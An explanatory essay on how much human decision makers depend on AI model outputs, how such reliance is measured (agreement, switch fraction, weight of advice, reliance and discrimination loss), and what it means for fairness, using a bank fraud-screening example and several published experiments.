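# How far human decision makers depend on an AI model's output, why it varies, and what it means for fairness

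## What does it mean to say that a person depends on a model?

Many decisions that shape people's lives are now made by a person who has first seen a score or recommendation that a computer model produced from the facts of the case. In the United States, judges consult risk scores before they detain or release defendants awaiting trial. Police forces, welfare offices, hospitals and banks use models in much the same way. The person is there partly as a safeguard, to notice when the model is wrong and overrule it, so it matters how readily that person goes along with the model.

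Model dependence is how much a person's decisions, and so their performance, change because they see the model's output. It results from reliance, which means letting the output settle or shift one's own decision. Someone who would have made the same decisions without the model has no model dependence, even if they always agree with it.

### A bank analyst and a fraud score

The running example is applications for bank accounts. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues (2022) published six large artificial datasets in *Turning the Tables*, modeled on the records of a real consumer bank. Fraudsters apply with a stolen or invented identity. Once the account is open, they run its credit line to the limit or use it to receive illicit payments, and the bank bears the loss because it cannot trace them. Between 0.85% and 1.5% of applications are fraudulent, depending on the month.

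*FiFAR* (Alves, Sampaio and colleagues, 2023) describes a common way of dividing the work. A model scores each application for the risk of fraud and flags the highest scorers. A human analyst reviews each flagged application and accepts or declines it, and the bank accepts the rest automatically. The paper's own model, set to flag 5% of honest applications, caught 57.9% of the fraudulent ones in the month used for tuning. Out of 10,000 applications, of which about 110 are fraudulent, it would flag roughly 64 fraudulent applications and 495 honest ones. If the analyst declined them all, she would turn away nearly eight honest people for each fraudster she stopped. Banks accept such lists because missed frauds are expensive. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the 5% setting treats one missed fraud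 as about as costly as 17 or 18 wrongly declined applications.

Smaller, invented numbers make it easier to see what the analyst herself adds. Suppose the bank gives her 100 old applications whose outcomes it already knows. It has included far more fraud than usual, because in an ordinary sample anyone who accepted everything would be right about 99% of the time. Working alone, she judges 75 correctly, so her baseline accuracy is 75%. The model's advice, either "accept" or "decline", is right on 85. The two sets of answers overlap as follows.

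| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst right on her own | 65 | 10 |
| Analyst wrong on her own | 20 | 5 |

Now she goes through the applications again with the model's advice and makes her final decisions. In practice she would remember some cases, but we assume she doesn't. Her own answers differ from the model's on 30 applications, and the advice can change her decision only on those. Her follow rate is the probability that, when the two answers differ, she adopts the model's instead of the one she would have given alone. If she takes the model's answer on 21 of the 30, her follow rate is 0.7. If 14 of those switches correct a mistake and 7 replace a right answer with a wrong one, she finishes with 82 correct decisions.

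The 7 spoiled answers are cases of over-reliance, which means following the model when it is wrong. On 6 other applications the model was right and she kept her own wrong answer, which is under-reliance. The overall gain of 7 points does not reveal either problem. The bank would also learn little from its logs. Her final decisions match the model's on 91 of 100 applications, but on 70 of those she would have given the same answer without it, so the match rate makes her look more deferential than she is.

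It also matters which 21 answers she changes. In the example she follows the model on 14 of the 20 disputes where it is right and on 7 of the 10 where it is wrong. Both are 70%, so she is not distinguishing its correct recommendations from its wrong ones. A colleague with an identical record on her own might also switch 21 times, but on 18 of the 20 correct recommendations and only 3 of the 10 wrong ones. That colleague would end with 90 correct decisions, more than the model gets right by itself.

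### When errors fall unevenly

Accuracy does not distinguish between accepting a fraudster and declining an honest applicant. The second mistake can leave a person with no bank account and no access to credit, and Jesus and colleagues point out that the European Union treats holding an account as a basic right. The false positive rate measures how often this mistake happens. It is the share of harmless cases that the model wrongly flags or the decision maker wrongly declines. In the screening example, the model's false positive rate is 5%, or 495 out of 9,890 honest applications. The share of its flags that are mistaken is much higher, at 89%, or 495 out of 559, because honest applicants vastly outnumber fraudsters.

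An overall false positive rate can hide large differences between groups. Alves and colleagues report that models trained on the bank data tend to raise more false alarms about customers aged 50 and over. Suppose a model wrongly flags 4% of honest applicants under 50 and 12% of older ones. The group gap is the difference between the two rates, 8 percentage points. The predictive equality ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, 0.33, where 1 would mean equal treatment on this measure. The percentages are made up, but Alves and colleagues did find a ratio of 0.33 for their model working alone. Both figures are useful because rates of 0.4% and 1.2% give the same ratio with a gap of less than one point.

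The name comes from work on criminal justice. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, define predictive equality as equal detention rates, across racial groups, among defendants who would not have gone on to commit a violent crime. For the bank the same condition reads

P(declined | honest, group) = P(declined | honest),

that is, among honest applicants, knowing someone's group tells you nothing about their chance of being turned away.

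Whether this is the right test of fairness is contested, partly for an arithmetical reason. Suppose that one in five applicants flagged by a score is a fraudster, whatever their age, and that everyone it leaves unflagged is honest. A flag then means the same thing for old and young, which is called calibration. Suppose also that fraudsters tend to pose as older people, so the score flags 300 of 1,000 older applicants and 100 of 1,000 younger ones. It then flags 240 of the 940 honest older applicants, about 26%, and 80 of the 980 honest younger ones, about 8%. The ratio of the younger rate to the older is 0.32, even though the groups differ only in how much fraud they contain.

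*Fairness in machine learning* (2020), a philosophical paper, builds on this conflict to argue that equal false positive rates are neither necessary nor sufficient for a fair procedure. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make a narrower claim: the best rule that equalizes false positive rates generally has to apply a different cut-off to each group, which conflicts with another common idea of fairness, that everyone should face the same standard. But learning that the score was calibrated does not help an honest 60-year-old who cannot open an account. The false positive rate seems the most useful measure for tracking what happens to people like her when an analyst uses a model's output, and it can be used without settling what fairness requires.

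A false positive rate is hard to measure because a bank never finds out whether the people it declined were honest. Researchers call this problem selective labeling. Jesus and colleagues could avoid most of it because the bank behind their data had done very little screening before it accepted people. A bank with a working fraud model usually has no record of how flagged applicants turn out, and would need to accept some on purpose to get one.

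### The two meanings of "algorithmic bias"

In most writing on AI, "algorithmic bias" means a fault in the model that makes its errors fall more heavily on one group than on another, as with the older applicants above. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, use the term in roughly this way, for the tendency of algorithms to learn systemic bias from historical data and perpetuate it. Some other authors use it for a person's leaning towards whatever the algorithm recommends.

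The fraud-detection papers belong to this other group. In *FiFAR*, Alves and colleagues write that the degree of "algorithmic bias" varies between humans, and they measure it by the model's impact on a human's performance. They reused the passage in a 2024 paper to explain how they built their simulated fraud analysts, but put "model dependence" first and kept "algorithmic bias" as another name for it. Both papers also discuss unfairness towards older customers, so a reader who takes "algorithmic bias" in its usual sense could easily mistake a statement about analysts for one about how the model treats age groups.

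Verrey, Neyroud and colleagues (2025) still use "algorithmic bias" to mean a human uncritically acting on a system's output. Their paper, *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts using a national database*, describes models that predict which convicted offenders in the UK will offend again. A paragraph after defining the term, they call the same idea "automation bias". Their remedy also targets the person, who makes a forecast before seeing the model's. But the work they cite for "algorithmic bias", a 2016 paper by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, is about whether risk scores can be fair to several groups at once. Most of their own paper is about that too, which makes it harder to notice that they use the term in two senses.

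The difference affects what the bank can do. If the model wrongly flags too many older applicants, the bank can retrain it or move its cut-off. If the analyst defers to the model too easily, a better model would reduce the harm but not change her habit. Each problem can occur without the other, since an analyst can defer blindly to a perfectly even-handed model or ignore a very uneven one. "Bias" may also be the wrong word for what Alves and colleagues measure. The analyst with the 100 old applications went from 75 correct decisions to 82 with the model's help, and it seems odd to call that a bias, although it would count as one by their measure.

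From here on, algorithmic bias means only that a model's errors fall more heavily on one group than on another. Model dependence is the change that a model's output makes to a person's decisions, whether it helps or hurts. Automation bias keeps its older and narrower meaning of deferring too much to a machine, even when other evidence contradicts it.

The fraud papers' citation for the phrase "algorithmic bias" is also a little awkward. Alves and colleagues credit it to Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, who do not use it for a bias in people and whose experiments found no evidence of automation bias. Those experiments tested whether people follow an algorithm's advice more than the same advice from a human expert, so people may still have followed both. An analyst in the bank who gave way to a colleague's note exactly as often as to the fraud score might have a follow rate of 0.7 and no automation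 bias in this sense. For the measurement itself, the fraud papers cite other studies, which did look at how a model changes people's performance.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Automation bias is the oldest of the three ideas. Psychologists including Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier described it in the late 1990s and 2000, mainly from studies of aviation, where crews had long worked with automated aids. They found that people deferred to a system while ignoring contrary information or not looking for any. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc give two explanations from that literature: people think automated systems are inherently superior, and they are reluctant to do the mental work of checking.

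More recent evidence suggests that the tendency is less consistent than the early studies implied. In a preregistered experiment published in June 2026, *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, education experts revised deliberately wrong scores on student work, some labelled as coming from an AI and others from a human. When the wrong score was too harsh, the experts' revised marks were 22% further from the objective rating under the AI label than under the human one. When it was too lenient, the label made no detectable difference. An analyst might likewise defer to a fraud score that points to declining a bank application but question one that points to accepting it, though grading student work is quite different from screening applications.

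Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey named it in 2015, after finding that people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes tended to avoid it even when it forecast better than the human alternative. Later work, which *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* surveyed in October 2026, found that the aversion depends strongly on the task and weakens when people get even a little control over the algorithm's output. Algorithm appreciation, a term Logg, Minson and Moore introduced in 2019, is the preference for algorithmic advice over human judgment. It seems to be stronger among people who are not experts in the subject.

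Aversion and appreciation describe how someone feels about a source of advice, while over-reliance and under-reliance depend on whether the advice was correct. In March 2025, *Algorithm, expert, or both?* described aversion as leading to under-reliance, and appreciation or automation bias as leading to over-reliance. That is reasonable as a description of tendencies. But suppose the bank's model got worse and was right on only 10 of the 30 applications where it and the analyst disagree. An analyst who refused to follow it might well be showing algorithm aversion, and she would make ten fewer mistakes than a colleague who always followed it.

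## How can a person's dependence on a model be measured?

The quickest way to find out how much people depend on a model is to ask them, but their answers are a weak guide to what they do. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found that participants who scored higher on a questionnaire about trusting and relying on an AI system followed its advice more often. But the correlation was only 0.425, so the scores accounted for about 18% of the variation in behavior. Most researchers therefore look at people's decisions instead.

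Researchers don't agree on how to measure a person's dependence on a model. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, most of them published between 2023 and 2025. Sixteen reported the accuracy of people's final decisions, thirteen some version of over-reliance, eight how often people agreed with the model, and eight how often they switched to its answer. The review left out experiments that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching, so those simple measures are probably more common in the field than these counts suggest.

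### Agreement

The agreement rate is the share of final decisions that match the model's output. A bank can compute it from its logs without asking its analysts for more data. But as the running example showed, most of the matches may be decisions the analyst would have made anyway.

The share of decisions that would match the model's anyway also grows with a person's skill. Suppose a model is right on 85% of accept-or-decline decisions, and two analysts never see its output. Each analyst matches the model when both are right or both are wrong. If the analysts' mistakes are unrelated to the model's, one who is right 60% of the time matches it on 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.15 = 57% of applications, and one who is right 95% of the time matches it on about 82%. A manager comparing their logs would conclude that the better analyst depends on the model more, even though neither has seen its output.

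The agreement rate limits how accurate a person's final decisions can be. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) calculates these limits for yes-or-no decisions. If a model is right 70% of the time and people go along with it 70% of the time, their final accuracy can be anywhere from 40%, when every override replaces a right answer, to 100%, when every override corrects a wrong one. Someone who overrides at random would average 58%.

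That 58% is the score of a person who overrides the model at random, which is not the same as being unable to judge its advice. A person who ignores the model, is right 70% of the time by her own judgment and makes mistakes unrelated to the model's would agree with it on 58% of cases and still score 70%. Someone who agreed with the model equally often but overrode it at random would score only 53%. The first person would therefore look good at spotting the model's errors, even though she never considered its advice.

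### Switching after advice

To separate agreement with a model from influence by it, researchers ask people to decide before they see the model's advice and again afterwards. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that the difference between agreement and influence matters ethically as well as statistically. An analyst who gives up a correct decision because of bad advice is in a different position from one who would have made the mistake anyway, even though their final decisions look the same. Schemmer and colleagues took this set-up from psychological research on advice, and 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it.

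With a first answer in hand, researchers can calculate the switch fraction, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) defines as

switch fraction = decisions switched to agree with the model ÷ decisions where the first answer differed from the model's.

This measure directly estimates the follow rate, which is 0.7 for the analyst. It excludes the applications where she and the model agreed from the start because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out, nobody can infer reliance from a case where the first answer already matches the advice.

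The switch fraction does not show whether switching was a good idea. The analyst and her more discerning colleague both score 0.7.

Asking people for an answer before they see the model's output may also change the behavior researchers want to measure. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions have no such first step. An analyst who opens a flagged application already knows that the model rated it suspicious. Someone who has just committed to an answer may cling to it, so a two-step experiment could understate how much she defers to the model in her actual work.

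### Weight of advice

Some advice is a number rather than a choice. An analyst might put the chance of fraud at 20%, see the model's estimate of 60% and settle on 50%. She has moved 30 points out of a possible 40, so her weight of advice is 0.75. In general,

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |advice − first estimate|.

A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it in full. (Raees and Papangelis print this fraction upside down, which would make it infinite for anyone who ignored the advice.)

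The weight of advice is useful because it captures partial movement toward the model's estimate. But an average of 0.5 could come from someone who always moves halfway to the model's estimate, or from someone who fully adopts half of its estimates and ignores the rest. The measure is undefined when the person's first estimate equals the advice, and erratic when the two are close. For example, an analyst who starts at 59%, sees 60% and ends at 61% scores 2. Like the switch fraction, the measure doesn't account for whether the advice was good.

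Only one of the 22 experiments used this measure, probably because nearly all of them had tasks with a fixed list of answers. On a yes-or-no question, each weight can only be 0 or 1, so the average equals the switch fraction.

### Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance

Schemmer and colleagues addressed this by reporting two rates. Relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which a person switches to the right answer after their first answer was wrong and the model's was right. Relative self-reliance is the share of cases in which a person keeps their first answer when it was right and the model's was wrong. Higher is better for both. Unlike agreement and switching, these rates distinguish the analyst from her colleague.

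| | Analyst | Colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 91% | 91% |
| Switch fraction | 70% | 70% |
| Relative AI reliance | 14 of 20 (70%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 of 10 (30%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Correct decisions, before and after | 75 and 82 | 75 and 90 |

Relative AI reliance is the follow rate on right advice, and relative self-reliance is one minus the follow rate on wrong advice. If a person follows right and wrong advice equally often, the two measures add up to 100%, as they do for the analyst, while her colleague's add up to 160%.

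The sum of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance is a useful check on published results. Schemmer and colleagues asked 199 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the model's advice was right on eight and wrong on eight. Among those who got advice without an explanation, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice. That seems generous, because the two figures add up to 101.5%, about what one would see if people ignored roughly 70% of the advice whether it was right or wrong.

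In another experiment, people do seem to have judged the advice. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, had 274 people identify birds in 12 photographs with help from a model that was right on seven. The group that saw the model's answers without explanations had a relative AI reliance of 41.1% and a relative self-reliance of 88.8%, which add up to almost 130%. Another group, which also saw similar photographs as examples, corrected more of their own mistakes (a relative AI reliance of 49.0%) but kept fewer of their right answers (a relative self-reliance of 79.3%). Accuracy rose by almost the same amount in both groups, 7.3 points with examples and 7.2 without, so accuracy alone would not have shown this difference in reliance.

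Measured reliance also depends on how the cases are averaged. Casolin and colleagues imagine two people, one who never follows the model and one who always does. If each starts out wrong on one case where the model is right, their pooled relative AI reliance is 1/2. If the second person starts out wrong on two such cases, it becomes 2/3, though neither person has changed how they respond to advice. Casolin and colleagues therefore calculate a rate for each person and average the rates. This gives everyone equal weight, but each person's rate is noisy because it is based on only a few cases. They also had to assign a placeholder rate of 50% to anyone who never disagreed with the model, which could pull a group's average towards the middle.

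Researchers also use "over-reliance" for different measures. The analyst gave up her correct answer on 7 of the 10 applications where she was right and the model was wrong, which is 70%. The formula in Raees and Papangelis's review divides the same 7 by all 30 disagreements, which gives 23%. An older approach, which they found in 10 of the 22 experiments, counts every final decision that matches wrong advice. By that count, she over-relied on 12 of the 15 applications where the model was wrong, or 80%, including five she would have got wrong without the model.

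### The effect on performance

Researchers can measure the performance effect without collecting a first answer on every case. They give a person some cases with the model's output and comparable cases without it, then compare how well she does on the two sets. Alves and colleagues use a measure of this kind in the fraud papers. The performance effect is usually what an employer cares about, but the overall change can be a badly misleading measure of dependence, as a little algebra shows.

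Call the person's baseline accuracy a, the model's accuracy q and the follow rate r. Assume for now that she follows right and wrong advice equally often. Strictly, r applies only where her answer and the model's differ, but where they match it makes no difference which one she gives, so we can treat her as following the model on a share r of all cases. On those she is right with probability q. On the rest she gives her own answer and is right with probability a. Her accuracy with the model is therefore

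(1 − r)a + rq,

and the change from her baseline is

(1 − r)a + rq − a = r(q − a).

The analyst has a = 0.75, q = 0.85 and r = 0.7, so her accuracy should change by 0.7 × (0.85 − 0.75) = 0.07, or 7 percentage points, which matches the observed change.

The change in an analyst's accuracy when she uses a model equals how often she follows it multiplied by how much more accurate it is than she is. If both are right 80% of the time, her accuracy stays the same however often she follows the model. Measuring dependence by the change in accuracy would then show none, even if she had handed over every decision and different applicants would probably be turned away.

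The formula also makes it hard to compare people. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time, and two analysts each follow it on half of their disagreements with it. An analyst who is right 60% of the time alone gains 10 percentage points in accuracy, while one who is right 75% of the time alone gains 2.5. The weaker analyst therefore looks four times as dependent, even though both defer equally often.

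The overall change in accuracy can reveal little about how much people depend on advice. In the hotel-review experiment, participants were right 55.5% of the time alone, and the advice was right 50% of the time. They followed about 29% of the advice that differed from their own answer, but their accuracy fell only to 53.94%, a loss of 1.56 points. The formula gives nearly the same loss, 0.29 × 5.5, or 1.6 points, though the close match is partly luck. For the group that also saw explanations, the same reasoning, with separate rates for right and wrong advice, gives a gain of under 1 point, but they gained 2.45 points.

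### Splitting the cases by whether the model was right

The change equals r(q − a), so dividing it by q − a gives an estimate of r. When q and a are close, however, dividing by a number near zero greatly magnifies small measurement errors. Looking separately at the cases where the model was right and those where it was wrong works better.

When the model is right, every answer she takes from it is right, so her accuracy is (1 − r)a + r. When the model is wrong, those answers are all wrong, so her accuracy is (1 − r)a. The difference between the two accuracies is r.

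Suppose a person is right 70% of the time on her own (a = 0.7), the model is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), and she follows its advice half the time (r = 0.5). Her overall accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.75, which is 5 points higher than her accuracy alone. She scores 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 = 0.85 where the model is right and 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 where it is wrong, and the difference, 0.5, is her follow rate. Following the model's advice halves her accuracy where the model is wrong, from 0.7 to 0.35, and those are the cases where her own judgment is most needed.

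The subtraction assumes that she would have done equally well alone on the cases the model got right and the cases it got wrong. Often she wouldn't, because applications that the model gets wrong tend to be harder for people too. The analyst with the 100 applications was right alone on 65 of the 85 where the model was right (76%) and on 10 of the 15 where it was wrong (67%). With the model's advice, she was right on 79 of the 85 (93%) and 3 of the 15 (20%). The difference is 73 points, a little above her true follow rate of 70%. The error is larger for someone who rarely follows the model. An analyst with the same record alone who never looked at the model's advice would seem to follow it 10% of the time.

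Researchers can fix this by measuring the baseline separately for each kind of case. For the analyst, that gives 0.7 on both. For yes-or-no decisions, the calculation uses the same counts as relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. But if researchers know from people who worked without the model how difficult the cases are, they can estimate the two rates without asking anyone to commit to a first answer.

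A person with good judgment about advice follows the model often when it is right and rarely when it is wrong. Suppose again that the person's accuracy alone is a = 0.7, the model's is q = 0.8, and their mistakes are unrelated. If she follows the model in 70% of the disagreements where it is right and 20% of those where it is wrong, her final accuracy is 0.91 when the model is right and 0.56 when it is wrong, or 0.84 overall. This is higher than both her accuracy alone and the model's. Across all disagreements she follows the model about 52% of the time, hardly more than the person who followed it 50% of the time regardless of whether it was right and had an accuracy of 0.75.

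Writing r₁ for the follow rate on right advice and r₂ for the rate on wrong advice, the change in accuracy is

r₁q(1 − a) − r₂(1 − q)a.

The first term is the share of cases in which she corrects a mistake, and the second is the share in which she gives up a right answer. When the model is as accurate as she is (q = a), the difference between them is a(1 − a)(r₁ − r₂). She can therefore gain from a model no more accurate than herself, but only if she follows its advice more often when it is right than when it is wrong.

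The bird experiment is close to that situation. Casolin and colleagues' participants were right 59.7% of the time alone and the model 58.3%, so a single follow rate would predict a slight loss. Instead, they gained 7.2 points. A rough calculation from group averages, using separate follow rates of 41.1% for right advice and 11.2% for wrong advice, predicts a gain of 6.9 points.

An overall figure can mislead researchers. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised a measure of appropriate reliance by 2.1 points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the researchers separated right from wrong advice, they found no sign that the explanations affected people's willingness to follow one more than the other. When the more detailed form of advice was wrong, people overrode it 37.7% of the time with explanations and 40.0% without, a difference well within chance.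 The explanations may still have been useful, but there is no evidence that they helped people notice mistakes.

### An experiment with clinicians

Most of these experiments use members of the public, but *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues, 2021) tested 220 clinicians in the United States who prescribed antidepressants, nearly nine in ten of them psychiatrists. Each clinician chose a drug for the patient in each of 17 short written cases. Five cases had no recommendation. The other 12 had one that was presented as a machine-learning model's, but the researchers had made it up so that they could control when it was wrong.

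Five experienced psychopharmacologists had rated 24 antidepressants for each patient as the best choice (1), a fair one (0.5) or the worst (0). A clinician's score for a patient was the experts' most common rating of the drug the clinician picked. Two-thirds of the recommendations were for drugs rated 1 and a third were for drugs rated 0, so a clinician who followed every recommendation would have averaged 0.667.

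Clinicians scored 0.357 alone and 0.356 with the model's recommendations. Judged by the overall effect on performance, they hardly depended on the model. But they scored 0.384 when the recommendation was correct and 0.299 when it was incorrect, and only the drop from their score alone was statistically significant. There were twice as many correct recommendations as incorrect ones, so a small gain from the correct ones canceled a loss about twice as large from the incorrect ones.

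This zero is different from the one in the algebra. The simulated model was much better than the clinicians, so anyone who followed its right and wrong recommendations equally often should have improved.

As a rough illustration, the formula can estimate r, how often clinicians followed the model. A correct recommendation has a value of 1, so 0.357 + r × (1 − 0.357) = 0.384, which makes r about 4%. An incorrect one has a value of 0, so (1 − r) × 0.357 = 0.299, which makes r about 16%. By this estimate, clinicians followed incorrect recommendations about four times as often as correct ones. But the gain from correct recommendations could easily be chance, so the true rate for them might be zero or much higher than 4%.

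The averages also fit another explanation. If clinicians followed 8.5% of recommendations regardless of quality, and the distraction of seeing a recommendation lowered their own score from 0.357 to 0.327, they would have scored 0.384 and 0.299, exactly as they did. The screen also listed five drugs, so clinicians could have taken an idea from the list without following the model's first choice. Jacobs and colleagues didn't collect clinicians' answers on the same cases before showing them the recommendations, so we can't choose between these explanations.

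Jacobs and colleagues also concluded that clinicians who knew more about machine learning were less likely to use the recommendations. The 40 clinicians who said they were not at all familiar with machine learning picked the recommended drug 34% of the time, while the 45 who said they were extremely familiar picked it 5% of the time.

That may be true, but 34% and 5% are agreement rates and share the problems of that measure. Clinicians who were more familiar with machine learning also made less accurate choices (a correlation of −0.188). Because most of the recommendations were for the best drug, a less accurate prescriber would have matched them less often even while ignoring them. The 5% figure is also odd, since someone picking at random from the 24 drugs would match the recommendation about 4% of the time. Yet the more familiar clinicians rated the recommendations as more helpful, which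 is another reason to be wary of questionnaires.

### Following too often, or following the wrong advice

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers reach contradictory conclusions about reliance because they mix up two problems. A person can follow a model too often or too rarely, and she can also follow it on the wrong cases. If she does worse with the model than it would do alone, it seems that she should have followed it more. But if most of her errors came from accepting its bad advice, it seems that she should have followed it less.

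Their "reliance level" is the follow rate. To find the best rate, they imagine a perfectly rational decision maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the model's answer, and picks whichever answer is more likely to be right. They compare four scores, which are easy to calculate in the bank analyst example.

1. The baseline is the better of always using her own answer and always using the model's. She is right on 75 applications and the model on 85, so the baseline is 85.
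2. The benchmark is the score of the rational decision maker. If the application files contained enough information to settle every dispute, it would be 95, since on five applications both answers are wrong.
3. The third score is the best that anyone could do with the analyst's follow rate. She switched on 21 applications and the model was right on only 20 of the disputed ones, so even a perfect chooser would make one bad switch and score 94.
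4. Her actual score is 82.

The gap between the benchmark and the baseline, 10 points here, is the most that combining the two sets of answers could add. Guo and colleagues divide two kinds of loss by this gap. Reliance loss comes from following the model too often or too rarely, and for the analyst it is (95 − 94)/10 = 0.1. Discrimination loss comes from failing to tell which advice to follow, and for her it is (94 − 82)/10 = 1.2. Her colleague has the same reliance loss but a discrimination loss of only 0.4. Telling the analyst to trust the model less would help little, because her follow rate is already about right. She needs help seeing which applications the model gets wrong.

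The information in a real file won't always be enough to settle a dispute, so 95 is too demanding a standard. Guo and colleagues therefore estimate the benchmark in two ways. The first estimate is too high because it treats the outcomes in the data as if the rational decision maker could have known them. The second is too low because it groups similar cases and allows only one choice for each group. Their main results use the higher estimate, and they report that the lower one supports the same conclusions.

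They then reanalyzed three published experiments. In the first, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with help from a model that was much better at it. Even the rational decision maker scored barely higher than the model did, so the experiment could hardly have shown people and model together doing better than the model alone, whatever the participants did.

In the second study, which is the most useful for understanding dependence, people answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with help from a model about as accurate as they were. The original researchers suspected that explanations had made people rely on the model too much. Guo and colleagues found that people followed it more often than they should have, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. Lowering people's general trust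 in the model would probably not have fixed the main problem.

In the third experiment, on predicting whether defendants would be re-arrested, some participants gave their own prediction before seeing the model's, and others saw the model's from the start. Reliance loss was lower among those who answered first, and discrimination loss was slightly higher. So asking for a first answer seems to change how often people follow a model without making them better at judging it. This limits what the two-step experiments that dominate the field can show about offices where people see the score straight away.

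The framework usefully allows scores other than accuracy. The bank could count a missed fraud as 17 or 18 times as costly as a wrongly declined application, which would change the best follow rate. But the method needs an estimate of what the person would have decided alone, and it assumes that she ends up with either her own answer or the model's, so it doesn't cover someone who moves partway towards the model's numerical estimate. Discrimination loss also combines misjudging the model with misjudging oneself, which might need different remedies. Guo and colleagues admit that in practice a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

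Researchers have studied a narrow range of people and tasks, and better formulas won't make up for that. Twenty of the 22 experiments in Raees and Papangelis's review relied on lay people or paid online workers, many of them doing tasks outside their experience. Most of the experiments treated reliance as fixed, though an analyst who works with the same fraud model for a year presumably learns something about how it behaves. Nearly all the measures classify advice as either right or wrong, which makes them hard to apply when a model drafts a paragraph of reasoning and the person keeps half of it.

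## How much do people defer, and how far do individuals differ?

In October 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, published a trial by its researchers Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin. They asked 61 professional data analysts to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand or end its advice program for farms. All the analysts had experience in causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to separate causes from coincidences. Fifty worked with Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, and the other 11 chose to work without an AI agent.

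The analysts had to settle four questions of method, such as how to measure productivity and whether to count every farm in the cooperative or only those in the program. Each question had two reasonable answers, and a coin flip decided, without the analysts' knowledge, which one the agent would favor. The agent had instructions to argue for its side without distorting the data, and to back down if the evidence went against it. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, a Romanian press report, the analysts ended up on the agent's side in 86% of these decisions.

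That 86% is an agreement rate, which usually mixes influence with coincidence. We can separate them here because the coin flip gave the agent an even chance of favoring whatever an analyst would have chosen alone, so someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time. If r is the follow rate, then 0.5 × (1 − r) + r = 0.86, so r is about 0.72, close to the 0.7 of the invented bank analyst.

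Some analysts stated a preference before the agent made its case. They switched 60% of the time when the agent argued for the other option and 6% of the time when it agreed with them. If the coin flips came out evenly, these analysts ended up on the agent's side in about 77% of decisions, so those without a stated preference must have gone along with it more than 86% of the time.

The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favored expanding the program to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended expansion, compared with 36% when it favored something else. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic*, an Italian report, describes the evidence for this effect as borderline, with a one-tailed p-value of 0.037 in the simple comparison and 0.069 in the main model, which took the analysts' characteristics into account. By that stage the analysts had numerical results and a threshold to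 compare them with. But the agent's earlier advice on method could have shaped those results, as Obozrevatel's *ИИ незаметно манипулирует нашими решениями* points out.

The analysts judged their own dependence poorly. In explaining their choices, 77% reused the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from. Just over half of those who answered a closing questionnaire thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, but the agent had influenced them about as much as it influenced those who said it had played the leading role.

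Both options were defensible every time, so the trial measured how much the agent influenced the analysts, not whether they relied on it too much. Three of the 50 people who used the agent made serious methodological errors, compared with six of the 11 who didn't use it, although those 11 had less experience on average and the two groups aren't comparable.

### Advice that is wrong by design

To measure the harm from deference, researchers have to give people bad advice. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, did this with questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. They chose details that online text rarely mentions, and a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got them wrong. Across five experiments, 3,132 people were each asked the same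 six questions and could decline to answer any of them.

In four of the experiments, people in the AI groups could choose whether to ask the AI, but in the last one its answer appeared on the screen automatically. The results below are from the last experiment, for people with no money at stake. Wrong answers are the remainder after subtracting the other two.

| | Without AI | With the AI's answer on screen |
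|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer | 35% | 1% |
| Right | 27% | 7% |
| Wrong | 38% | 92% |

In the pooled experiments without money at stake, people were right 27.5% of the time alone and 9.2% of the time with the AI. When a model is always wrong, a person's accuracy with it is (1 − r)a, where r is the follow rate and a is their accuracy alone, so r is about 1 − 9.2/27.5, or 67%. The AI displaced about two-thirds of people's right answers and nearly all of their "I don't know" answers. As with the farm analysts, people who had no answer of their own seem to have been the easiest to sway. Confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 on a 100-point scale in the one experiment that asked about it.

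Paying people 10 cents for a right answer and charging them 10 cents for a wrong one raised accuracy from 7% to 14% among those who saw the AI's answer automatically, but people working without the AI were right 27% of the time.

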